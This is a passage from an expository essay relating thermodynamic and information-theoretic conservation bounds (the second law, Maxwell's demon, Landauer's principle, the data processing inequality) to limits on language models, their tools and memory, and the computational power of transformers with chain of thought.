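# Conservation bounds, closed systems, and AI models with tools and memory

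## What a conservation bound says, and about which system

A conservation bound is a limit on what a system can do, derived from tracking the amount of some quantity. If nothing inside the system can create the quantity, the system can never hold more of it than it started with plus whatever came in from outside. Energy is the standard example. The term also loosely covers inequalities such as the second law of thermodynamics, under which physical processes can create entropy but not destroy it. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder and of how much of a system's energy can no longer do work.

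Applying a conservation bound requires no knowledge of mechanism, so a patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking at the gears. Researchers in artificial intelligence have claimed similarly general limits for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which produce text one fragment at a time. These claims concern how much computing a model can do per fragment, how many facts its fixed parameters can hold, or whether copies of a model can learn anything from each other that none of them knew before. But the models in daily use run inside software that lets them search the web, execute programs, save notes and exchange messages with other models. Whether a limit on the model alone also holds for the model and its software together depends on what one counts as part of the system, a question physicists have long dealt with.

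### Systems and boundaries

In thermodynamics, a system is whatever part of the world someone chooses to analyse. IUPAC's *system* (1997), an entry in the compendium of terms of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, begins "Arbitrarily defined part of the universe". Everything else is the surroundings, and the boundary between the two may be physical, such as the glass of a flask, or notional. LibreTexts' *Thermodynamic Systems*, a chapter of an online chemistry textbook, gives the example of an open flame, whose edge could be defined by temperature, colour or chemical composition. None of these is uniquely correct, but the analysis has to use the same one throughout.

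LibreTexts classifies systems by what can cross their boundary. An open system exchanges both matter and energy with its surroundings, a closed system exchanges only energy, and an isolated system exchanges neither. Many statements of the second law don't distinguish closed systems from isolated ones. OpenStax's *Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, from a college physics textbook, describes entropy as increasing "in a closed system, such as the universe", though the strict term is "isolated". The difference matters because a sealed bottle of water in a freezer is closed in the strict sense, but its entropy falls. Some AI papers use "closed" differently, for a system that receives no new information after the start, however much electricity it draws. A system is open with respect to any quantity that enters or leaves it.

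The bookkeeping has one form throughout:

change inside = amount produced inside + net inflow

The exchange term is the net inflow, or what enters minus what leaves. The production term is zero for energy and zero or positive for entropy. The familiar claim that entropy never decreases follows when the exchange term is zero.

An example from OpenStax shows how the choice of boundary determines whether an entropy change counts as flow or production. Suppose 4,000 joules of heat pass from a large hot body at 600 kelvin to a large cold one at 250 kelvin. Heat carries entropy equal to its amount divided by the temperature, so the hot body loses 6.67 joules per kelvin and the cold body gains 16.0. With a boundary around either body alone, the whole change is flow across the boundary. With a boundary around both, nothing crosses, but total entropy still rises by 9.33 joules per kelvin. This increase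 is production, and it belongs to neither body alone. If a reservoir at 100 kelvin is available to absorb waste heat, the transfer also permanently reduces the work that could be extracted by 933 joules.

### Freezing a kilogram of water

Freezing 1 kg of water at a constant 0 °C (273 kelvin) removes 334 kilojoules of heat, so the water's entropy falls by 334/273, or about 1.22 kilojoules per kelvin. (OpenStax does the same calculation for melting.) This does not violate the second law, because the water is not isolated and the outflow of heat accounts for the whole decrease.

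The law applies again once the boundary includes the freezer and the room around it. Suppose the room is at 293 kelvin (20 °C). The freezer returns to its starting state after each cycle, so its entropy does not change. The room must therefore gain at least the 1.22 kilojoules per kelvin that the water lost, which at 293 kelvin takes at least 358 kilojoules of heat. The water supplied only 334, so at least 24.5 kilojoules must come through the electric cable as work, which brings in energy but no entropy.

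This calculation doesn't depend on the compressor or refrigerant, so an engineer could reject a freezer advertised to do the job on 10 kilojoules without seeing the design. The room would gain 344 kilojoules of heat, which raises its entropy by 1.17 kilojoules per kelvin. The water would lose 1.22, so total entropy would fall. Real freezers need more than the minimum. If the cold plate is at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), for example, the least possible work about doubles, to 50 kilojoules, because the heat has to be moved from a colder place than the water. Water left outdoors at −5 °C freezes without a machine. As the University of Texas at Austin's *Entropy Change of Surroundings (and Total)* explains, the second law concerns the entropy change of everything, and here the cold air gains slightly more entropy than the water loses.

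The common mistake is to apply a law to part of a system when it holds only for the whole. The best-known example is the argument that evolution breaks the second law because organisms are more ordered than the matter they grew from, which leaves out the sunlight the Earth absorbs. In *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, Bunn (2009) drew the boundary around the Sun, the Earth and the radiation leaving both. He deliberately overestimated the entropy reduction that life requires and found that sunlight would offset it in about 10 million seconds, less than a year.

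The mistake takes two forms with AI. One is to prove that a model alone cannot do something and conclude that no system containing the model can. The other is to see the larger system do it and conclude that the limit on the model was false.

### Information passed along a chain

Information can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017), an introduction to information theory, uses a guessing game in which someone draws a card from an endless deck and a player guesses its suit. The four suits are equally likely, so the player starts with two bits of uncertainty. Hearing that the card is red leaves two suits and removes one bit, so the mutual information between suit and colour is one bit. Hearing that it is a seven leaves all four suits as likely as before, so the mutual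 information between suit and face value is zero. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits that knowing Y gives about X.

The data processing inequality is the theorem that nobody can raise this number by working on Y. Let X be a source, Y what someone received from it, and Z the result of any processing of Y. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

on the condition that Z depends on X only through Y, that is, that the processing has no further access to the source. Probability theorists describe such a chain as Markov. The proof is short, and it shows exactly where the condition comes in. One can add up the information that Y and Z together carry about X in either order:

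I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The bar means "given", so I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has Y. If Z comes from Y alone, it adds nothing and the term is zero. The last term, I(X;Y|Z), is never negative. So I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

Without the condition, subtracting one line from the other gives

I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) = I(X;Z|Y) − I(X;Y|Z)

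and this has the same shape as the entropy accounts. On the left is the change. On the right are the fresh information about the source that came in along the way and, with a minus sign, what the processing threw away. The inequality is the special case with no inflow. The direction is the reverse of that for entropy: inside the boundary, information about a source can vanish but cannot come into being.

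A relay makes the loss concrete. Suppose the source is one bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and each person in a line copies it to the next with a 10% chance of flipping it. Sagawa and Ueda (2012), in *Information Thermodynamics*, a review of how measurement bears on the second law, give the formula for such a noisy channel, which in bits is

I = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

where ε is the chance that the copy is wrong. The first copy carries 0.53 bits about the source. The second is right if both steps went well or both went wrong, so with probability 0.82, and carries 0.32 bits. The third is right with probability 0.756 and carries 0.20. However clever the last person in the line may be, working on the third copy alone will not bring the rest back.

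Two independent readings of the source itself, each with the same 10% error, together carry 0.74 bits. The second reading adds 0.21 bits that no processing of the first could have produced. This doesn't violate the bound, because the second reading went back to the source. The best guess about the bit is still right only 90% of the time, but the second reading helps show when to trust it. The guess is right about 99% of the time when the readings agree, and only half the time when they disagree, which happens in 18% of cases. A measure that counted only correct guesses would miss this gain.

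The information theorist Thomas Cover proposed that data processing inequalities are second laws for systems that compute without an external memory. Buscemi (2016), in *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws*, calls such systems "computationally isolated" and pairs the terms of the theory with those of thermodynamics, with external memory taking the place of the heat reservoir. If the chance of guessing a message correctly from the signal rises over time, something stored elsewhere must have come back in. Buscemi also proves a converse. If that chance never rises between an earlier and a later moment, for every possible message, then some process with no outside memory could have turned the earlier signal into the later one. The converse fails for mutual information, which is why he uses the chance of a correct guess. Buscemi calls the correspondence with thermodynamics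 formal. He claims no exchange rate between heat and memory, and only speculates about a deeper link through Maxwell's demon, the imagined being that seems to defeat the second law using only its observations and memory.

### Information, computation and storage

Claims about the limits of AI concern three different things that are easy to confuse: information, computation and storage. Information about something is how far a text or a state narrows down some fact about the world, and it is what the relay loses. Computation is work done on what is already there, measured either in total steps or in the number of steps that must happen one after another. Storage is the number of bits that a set of parameters or a disk can hold.

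The first two differ for a large number and its prime factors. Let N be a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Every whole number has exactly one set of prime factors, so N determines its factors and the factors determine N. Going from one to the other is therefore a one-to-one renaming. Grünwald and Vitányi point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that such a renaming leaves mutual information unchanged, while processing that merges cases can only lower it. So the factors add zero bits for someone who already has N. Yet nobody has published a method for ordinary computers to factor well-chosen numbers of this size in a practical amount of time, although any laptop can multiply the two primes in far less than a second.

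A bound on information therefore does not limit computation. A system that receives no outside information could still spend a year factoring N, and the result would be useful to its owner. Chodrow also notes that processing can make a calculation tractable or reduce the effect of noise, even though it cannot create information. So closed debate among copies of a model could be useful even if, as claimed, it loses information. Conversely, a cable can transmit an entire library without doing any computation.

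A store of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, and Sagawa and Ueda prove an inequality that implies it cannot carry more than n bits of information about anything. This limit is a poor guide to how useful the store is. A full disk may contain nothing relevant to a question, and a pocket calculator multiplies numbers correctly without storing a table of their products.

### The parts of an AI system

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. Training adjusts the weights using text that software has first split into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field, Barolo (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and the training text of modern models at trillions of tokens. The training text is collected up to a date called the knowledge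 cutoff, and in ordinary use the weights do not change after training.

To produce text, a computer runs the input through the model's layers once, in a forward pass, to get the next token. The software adds this token to the input and runs another pass. The input to a pass is called the context, and its maximum length is the context window. A model may also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text joins the context, so later passes can build on the results of earlier ones.

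The rest lies outside the model proper. In a tool call the model writes a request, other software carries it out (a web search, say, or a short program), and the result returns to the context. Retrieval brings in documents from an outside store. External memory is storage beyond weights and context that the model can write to and read from later. The harness is the software that manages all this, including retries when something fails. Several agents, meaning models that run in such loops to carry out a task, may also send each other messages, whether they are copies of one model or different ones. One can therefore draw the boundary in at least four places:

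| Boundary drawn around | What lies inside | What crosses |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The weights and one run through the layers | The context comes in, one token goes out |
| The model with its own text | Also the chain of thought | A prompt comes in, an answer goes out |
| The model in its harness | Also the external memory and programs run on the spot | Search results, documents, replies from people |
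| Several agents together | Also the messages between them | Whatever any of them takes in from elsewhere |

A claim about the first row does not automatically apply to the third. How far it applies depends on which quantity it limits (information about something, computation or storage), where the system's boundary lies, what crosses that boundary, and what remains of the limit once the system is open. That last point has no standard answer. The limit may disappear, move to the point where things enter the system, or hold for the larger system as it did for the smaller one, and occasionally it turns out never to have applied to the larger system.

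The claim that a model cannot report events after its knowledge cutoff is a bound on information about later events, and the system it describes is the trained weights. The context, which may be only a user's question, enters from outside that system. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, Barolo gives a cutoff of September 30, 2024. With a search tool, the same model can report the result of an election held last week, so the claim is false of the model in its harness. The weights still hold nothing about that election beyond what one could have guessed in September 2024, so everything else in the answer is limited to what the search tool returns. If the search returns a page with the wrong winner, the model has little else to check it against.

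## Maxwell's demon: the second law once memory is counted

In an 1867 letter to the physicist Peter Tait, James Clerk Maxwell described an imaginary creature that seemed able to violate the second law by watching gas molecules and acting on what it saw. William Thomson later named it Maxwell's demon. Bhattacharyya and Jarzynski (2022), in *From a feedback-controlled demon to an information ratchet in a double quantum dot*, trace more than a century of research on heat and information to Maxwell's letter.

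Suppose a gas at one temperature fills a box divided in two by a wall with a small hole. The molecules move at different speeds, and the demon opens the hole only when a fast one comes from the right or a slow one from the left. The left side gradually becomes hot and the right side cold, and an engine running between them can then do work, although nobody did any work on the gas. Sagawa and Ueda point out that the demon both measures and chooses its action according to the result, which engineers call feedback control. A household thermostat does this too, but it responds only to an average, whereas the demon measures and acts on single molecules.

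### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule, which made it possible to calculate how much the demon gains. His engine works in a cycle:

1. One molecule moves about in a box whose walls stay at temperature T.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle, so that the molecule is in the left or the right half with equal chance.
3. The demon looks to see which half holds the molecule. The answer is one bit.
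4. The demon lets the molecule push the partition slowly into the empty half, all the way to the end wall, and the moving partition lifts a weight.

A single molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy per molecule. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from half the box to the whole box, gives the work:

W = kT ln 2

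At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so an engine running a billion cycles per second would deliver about 3 picowatts. The molecule does not cool, because the walls replace the energy it gives to the partition. At the end the box is as it was at the start, and heat from a single source has become work, which the second law rules out for any complete cycle. The demon needs the measurement to know which way to let the partition move.

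*Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014) describes an electronic version. Two tiny metal islands, joined by a junction that electrons can tunnel through, replace the two halves of the box, and one extra electron replaces the molecule. An electrometer detects which island holds the extra electron, and a rapid change in the controls then traps it there. The other electrons in the islands are the source of heat.

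### The cost of a blank memory

Szilard thought the measurement must create enough entropy to preserve the second law. In 1951 Léon Brillouin argued, from a specific model of measurement, that observing the molecule takes more than kT ln 2 of energy. The computer scientist Charles Bennett later constructed a model of a memory that could record the result without any work, so something other than measurement had to preserve the law. He found the explanation in a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer had published in 1961.

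Landauer's principle concerns operations whose output does not determine their input. Resetting a memory to 0 is the simplest example, since the result is 0 whatever the memory held before. A memory with two equally likely states has entropy k ln 2, and the reset reduces this to zero. Under the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of heat.

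Bennett applied this to the demon. After one cycle the engine is back in its starting state, but the demon's memory, which was blank, now contains "left" or "right". Writing the answer into a blank memory need not lose information, because someone who sees the record can still tell where the molecule was. Clearing the record merges two possible memory states into one, so by Landauer's principle it requires work, which cancels the work that the engine produced. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) credits Oliver Penrose with reaching the same conclusion independently.

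A demon could put off erasing its memory, and the energy that requires, by using fresh memory for every measurement. A blank gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, would let it extract about 23 picojoules at room temperature before the memory was full. The second law would still hold, because the memory would have gone from an orderly state to a disordered one.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes in full an experiment, first reported in 2012, that measured the heat released by erasing a bit. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switching between two points a micrometre apart created two wells that could hold the bead, one for 0 and one for 1. At full laser power, the barrier between the wells was so high that the bead would cross it only about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered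 the barrier, pushed the bead towards the 0 well by moving the water past it, and raised the barrier again. They used the same push whichever well the bead started in, and repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

Slower erasures released less heat. The best fit to the data was a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the duration of the push. A ten-second push released about 1.5 kT, roughly twice Landauer's minimum of 0.693 kT, and the fit gave 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow push. The data don't establish agreement this close. Measurements repeated with the same settings varied by about 0.15 kT, and the experimenters counted only the heat from the push, having estimated by simulation that the remaining steps contributed about a tenth of the minimum. They also averaged only over the runs in which the bead ended in the correct well. In their slowest procedure, about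 20% of runs failed, and the average heat over all runs was 0.26 kT, still above the 0.19 kT that theory requires for such an unreliable erasure.

Some runs released less heat than the minimum, and in a few the bead absorbed heat. Landauer's principle limits the average heat released over many runs, and random kicks from the water sometimes did part of the work.

### The second law with an information term

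The generalised law that Sagawa and Ueda proved covers demons that make mistakes as well as perfect ones. It uses free energy, the part of a system's energy that can become work at a fixed temperature. Without measurement, the work extracted from a system in contact with one source of heat cannot exceed the drop in the system's free energy. With measurement, the limit is

W ≤ −ΔF + kT I

where ΔF is the change in free energy and I is the mutual information between the state of the system and the result of the measurement. Here I is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The last term is the exchange term. Szilard's engine reaches the limit exactly: its free energy is the same before and after, and one bit allows kT ln 2 of work.

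Suppose instead that the demon misreads the molecule's position 10% of the time. If it still let the partition go all the way, it would have to compress the molecule to zero volume in one case in ten. The best strategy is to stop the partition when the side believed to hold the molecule fills 90% of the box. The engine then gains 0.59 kT when the reading is right and loses 1.61 kT when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.37 kT. Like the first copy in the relay, such a reading carries 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats, so the average gain again equals the limit exactly.

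Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, tested the law on a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across. The pair was attached to a glass plate at a single point, and random kicks from the surrounding fluid made it rotate. An electric field made the pair's potential energy vary with its angle like a spiral staircase, with hills about 3 kT high and an overall climb of about 1.1 kT per turn. Left alone, the pair drifted downward. A camera recorded its angle every 44 milliseconds. If heat alone had carried the pair into a chosen region near the top of a hill, the computer inverted the field, so that the hill became a valley and the pair settled one step higher.

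The pair climbed when the switch came 1.1 milliseconds after the picture. It was in the chosen region in 5.9% of the pictures, so each picture yielded 0.22 nats of information on average. Per cycle, the pair gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the work done by the switching, which is 28% of the maximum possible with that information. Sagawa and Ueda attribute the shortfall to the switch being sudden rather than gradual, and to the experimenters not using the information when the pair was outside the region. When the delay was much longer than the roughly 10 milliseconds the pair needed to settle into a valley, the information was out of date and the pair went down the stairs again.

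Toyabe and colleagues' result was 28% of the limit, which is a loose test of it, so they also checked an equality. A certain average over all the cycles must equal 1 without feedback, and with feedback it must equal a number that they measured separately by running the cycles in reverse. The average and this number agreed over a broad range of delays.

The experiment did not test the balance for the whole system as closely, because the demon was a camera and a computer. Assuming the computer drew 50 watts, it used about 2 joules in each 44-millisecond cycle, while the beads gained about 2.6 × 10⁻²² joules, so the system as a whole was far from violating the second law.

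For the demon's side, Sagawa and Ueda give two more limits, one on the work needed to record the measurement and the other on the work needed to erase it:

W(measure) ≥ ΔF(memory) − kT H + kT I

W(erase) ≥ −ΔF(memory) + kT H

H is the information needed to write down the result, and ΔF(memory) is the average change in the memory's free energy when it takes up a record. When one adds the two limits, these terms cancel:

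W(measure) + W(erase) ≥ kT I

This is at least as much as the measurement allows the engine to gain. How the total divides between the two steps depends on the memory. Putting numbers into the limits for Szilard's engine gives the following, in units of kT:

| Demon's memory | Least work to measure | Least work to erase | Sum | Most work from the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal wells, no errors | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
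| Blank state's well four times as large, no errors | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two equal wells, 10% of readings wrong | −0.33 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

All the work is needed for erasure in the first row, which is Bennett's case, and for measurement in the second, as Szilard expected. The negative entry in the third row means the memory could in principle supply work while taking up a partly random record. Bennett's claim that erasure always takes kT ln 2 of work per bit therefore holds only for symmetric memories, while the limit on the sum of measurement and erasure work holds for all three.

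### What a controller can gain from measuring

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a similar limit for controllers in general, with no mention of heat. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, state it as

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

A controller can reduce a system's entropy by at most ΔH(open) in one action if it acts without measuring the system. If it first measures the system's state X, the reduction ΔH(closed) is at most ΔH(open) + I(X;C), where I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the controller's choice C. Each bit measured therefore adds at most one bit of entropy reduction.

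Suppose a switch is on or off with equal chance, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without measuring the position, the controller cannot make it more predictable. If the controller measures first and flips the switch whenever it is on, the switch always ends up off, and one bit of measurement has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the controller misreads the position 10% of the time, the switch ends up on 10% of the time. The uncertainty then falls by 0.53 bits, which again equals the information in the reading.

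The blind term, the entropy a controller can remove without measuring, can be greater than zero. The bead experiment by Bérut and colleagues pushed the bead into the same well wherever it started, which removed nearly a bit of entropy without any measurement and transferred it to the water as heat. So a claim that a controller removed more entropy than it measured isn't evidence against the limit until we know how much it could have removed blindly.

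When a controller measures repeatedly, only new information counts. If the molecule in Szilard's box has not had time to move, a second perfect measurement adds no information. Cao and Feito also describe Wojciech Zurek's result that the demon can compress its record before erasing it, in principle without spending energy. The minimum energy needed for erasure therefore depends on the length of the record's shortest description, and a thousand identical readings take little more energy to erase than one. In 2012 Cao and Feito still listed the exact relation between these two results as an open problem.

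The useful output of a controlled system is not always proportional to the information its controller gathers. Cao and Feito studied one type of molecular ratchet, in which a controller switches a force on and off to make particles drift in one direction. They report that the limit on the extra power is proportional to the information per measurement, while the limit on the extra speed is proportional to the square root of that information. Cutting the information to a quarter therefore only halves the limit on the extra speed.

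### Blank tape as fuel

Under these limits, the demon need not be intelligent, or even separate from the engine. People had long tried to imagine a simple device that could replace it. Marian Smoluchowski considered a spring-loaded trapdoor between two chambers, meant to let molecules through in one direction only. It fails because a door light enough for one molecule to push open also jiggles with heat and lets molecules back through. Bennett argued that such a device could work if it had a memory to write on.

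Barato and Seifert (2014), in *Stochastic thermodynamics with information reservoirs*, analyse a small example simplified from a model by Dibyendu Mandal and Christopher Jarzynski. The system has a lower state with energy 0 and an upper state with energy E, and it exchanges heat with its surroundings. A tape moves past it one bit at a time. While a bit is in place, it changes from 0 to 1 whenever heat lifts the system to the upper state, and back to 0 whenever the system drops down. If the next bit is 0 and arrives while the system is in the upper state, the mechanism lowers the occupied level to zero energy, which releases E as work, and swaps the labels of the two levels, so the system is again in the lower state.

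If the tape comes in with nothing but zeros, it goes out with a random mixture of zeros and ones, and heat has become work. The limit is

W ≤ kT [H(outgoing tape) − H(incoming tape)]

per bit. When E equals kT and the tape moves slowly, about 27% of the outgoing bits are ones. The machine delivers 0.27 kT of work per bit, against a limit of 0.58. The tape supplies no energy, since a 0 and a 1 have the same energy, and all the work comes from the heat. Its contribution is room for disorder. Barato and Seifert call it an information reservoir, meaning a store that enters the entropy balance but not the energy balance. With a tape that is already half ones, the same machine runs the other way. It consumes 0.23 kT of work per bit and lowers the entropy of the tape by 0.11 nats.

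The same device also has a description with a demon in it. In Barato and Seifert (2013), in *Unifying Three Perspectives on Information Processing in Stochastic Thermodynamics*, a controller checks the system at intervals and swaps the energy levels when it finds the system in the upper state. The fraction of ones on the incoming tape becomes the controller's error rate. Every movement and every joule of work is the same in both descriptions, but the limits differ. A third description treats the device as an ordinary steady flow between reservoirs. Barato and Seifert derive all three limits from a single theorem. For a slow tape with 5% ones and E equal to kT, the machine delivers 0.22 kT per bit, and the formulas give:

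| Description | Limit on work per bit | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tape | 0.38 kT | Increase in the tape's entropy |
| Measurement and feedback | 0.41 kT | Mutual information between system and controller |
| Ordinary steady flow | 0.64 kT | Work that a second machine of this kind needs to restore the tape |

The tape gives the tightest of the three limits. Barato and Seifert call the feedback description thermodynamically incomplete because it leaves out the energy needed to measure and erase. The third row covers the full cycle, in which running the machine and then restoring the tape with a second one yields 0.22 kT but uses 0.64 kT, a net loss of 0.43 kT per bit. With this restoring method, the energy used grows without limit as the incoming tape approaches all zeros.

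Bhattacharyya and Jarzynski show how to turn a more complicated demon into a tape machine. They start with a controller that monitors one electron in a pair of quantum dots, structures so small that each can hold a single extra electron. By changing the dots' energy levels at the right moments, the controller moves electrons from left to right against a voltage without doing net work. In the tape version, a tape of bits replaces the controller, so nothing observes the electron or makes decisions. The energy levels can change only when a bit flips at the same time, from 0 to 1 for the forward direction, so an excess of zeros on the tape drives electrons against the voltage.

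### The charge of circularity

In the late 1990s the philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton used a dilemma to challenge the claim that Landauer's principle explains why the demon fails. If we assume that the demon and its memory are ordinary physical systems to which the second law applies, the demon fails by assumption, and talk of information adds nothing. If we don't assume this, the defence of the second law needs an independent principle connecting information with entropy, and they saw no good reason to believe that Landauer's principle could be that principle.

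The argument given above for the principle is open to this charge. It starts from the fall in the memory's entropy and uses the second law to conclude that the surroundings must gain as much. Someone who doubted the second law would have no reason to accept that step. Bérut and colleagues reason the same way in the introduction to their experiment.

In his 2003 reply, Bennett agreed that Landauer's principle is in a sense a consequence or restatement of the second law, but argued that it still has explanatory value. The principle does help show where in the demon's cycle the compensating entropy appears, which the second law alone leaves open. Brillouin accepted the second law as firmly as Bennett did, but put that entropy in the wrong part of the cycle for a memory that can record without work.

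Another response is to derive the principle from more basic physics. Funo, Ueda and Sagawa (2018), in *Quantum Fluctuation Theorems*, consider a system and its surroundings that evolve together according to the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. They assume that the two start out uncorrelated, with the surroundings in thermal equilibrium. The total entropy production then equals a quantity that is provably never negative. Both the second law and Landauer's principle follow, even if the surroundings are small.

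This derivation does not take the second law as a premise, but it does assume that the surroundings start in equilibrium, which Earman and Norton might question. Funo and colleagues call this assumption crucial, because equilibrium is the state with the most entropy for a given energy. A critic can say that this builds in much of what the law asserts. Still, the assumption concerns only the initial state of the surroundings and does not restrict the demon's mechanism, however clever. The starting conditions do matter, because a quantum memory already correlated with its surroundings can violate Landauer's limit, as Sagawa and Ueda note.

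The experiments provide some independent support, though less than one might expect. Bérut and colleagues calculated the heat from the bead's movements and the applied force, using a standard model of a particle in water at thermal equilibrium, rather than measuring it with a thermometer. Their result also shows only that one memory behaves as the theory predicts, while the demon puzzle concerns every possible device.

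Earman and Norton's dilemma matters if Landauer's principle is offered as a reason to believe the second law, because the principle adds little that the law did not already contain. It does not undermine the principle as an explanation, for someone who already accepts the law, of how Toyabe's beads can climb on heat alone. The rule that a cycle cannot turn heat from one source into work is false for the beads or the molecule alone. The violation is at most kT times the information that crossed the boundary, and under the assumptions above the rule holds once the boundary includes the memory. An inventor's claim to draw work from a glass of lukewarm water may therefore be true of the glass alone, and a patent examiner would need to ask what has happened to the memory.

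## One forward pass and a long chain of thought

A memory also changes what a language model can do, though here the limit is on computation rather than entropy. Theorists have proved limits on what a model of fixed depth can compute in one forward pass. A chain of thought uses many passes, so those limits need not apply to it.

### What fits into one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the vectors at its own and earlier positions, a step called attention, and then runs the result through a small fixed calculation. The number of layers, called the model's depth, does not change with the length of the input.

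Theorists study what such a machine can compute by comparing it with circuits of logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this approach. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how much has to happen in sequence when everything else happens in parallel. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

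A single pass stays inside TC0 if the model calculates with about log n bits per number, just enough to label each of the n positions (10 bits for 1,000 positions, 20 for a million). Only the weighted average in each layer involves the whole input, and it requires summing at most n numbers. Majority gates can do that in a fixed number of stages. A majority gate with some inputs fixed at 0 or 1 tests whether at least k of the others are 1. A row of n such gates, one for each k, can count the ones among n bits, and addition reduces to this kind of counting. Each layer is therefore a circuit of fixed depth, and so is a fixed stack of layers. The argument holds for any weights, just as the second law holds for any freezer.

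What a transformer can compute depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Unlimited precision would make transformers far more powerful, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that researchers widely regard it as unrealistic. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the number of bits fixed, since real models typically use 16 or 32. They proved that a single pass can then solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones.

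TC0 is powerful enough to include multiplying, dividing and sorting whole numbers, but it probably excludes problems in which each step needs the result of the one before. One example is following a finite-state machine, a computer with a fixed number of internal states and no other storage, through a long series of state changes. Another is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network.

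The word "probably" is needed because these limits are unproven. State-following belongs to NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to log n. Theorists conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. The exclusion of graph connectivity rests on a similar conjecture about problems solvable with very little working memory. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

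### A thousand swaps of five objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to find their final order after a list of 1,000 swaps, each exchanging the objects in two positions. The sequence of the swaps matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. A light switch is easier, because whether it ends up flipped depends only on the number of presses, and TC0 circuits can count. With four or fewer objects, the swapping problem still breaks down into a fixed number of counting problems, but with five it does not. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as anything in NC1, so a TC0 circuit that did it for lists of every length would make TC0 and NC1 equal.

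The task is easy if the model writes out its steps. Five objects have 120 possible orders and there are 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries can give the next order for every combination of current order and swap. In each pass, the model finds the last order it wrote and the next swap on the list, looks up the entry and writes down the result. After 1,000 passes it has the answer.

Without written steps, the layers have to do everything, but they don't have to go through the list one swap at a time. They can combine neighbouring swaps into 500 rearrangements, combine those into 250, and arrive at a single rearrangement after ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer with

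4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can follow any finite-state machine through n changes and give a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether the objects are back in their original order. For 1,000 swaps that is 45 layers. An 80-layer model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, would by the same formula be deep enough for 262,144.

They also trained models to compose rearrangements of five objects (only the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce), on sequences of up to 1,024. For each model they recorded the length up to which it was at least 95% accurate. The best runs at each depth fitted

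layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

which gives 32 layers for a length of 1,000. That figure is an extrapolation, since the deepest models had 24 layers, for which the line gives a length of about 310. Larger vectors helped much less. With six layers, doubling the length of the vectors added only about seven more rearrangements.

If the conjecture is true, the TC0 bound implies that for any fixed depth and vector size, some lists of swaps are too long for a single pass, but it does not imply that a list of 1,000 is too long.

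### How power grows with the number of steps

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main theorems on written steps, which use slightly different idealisations of attention. With about log n bits of precision, the picture is as follows:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every finite-state machine, and at most what takes roughly n² time |
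| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

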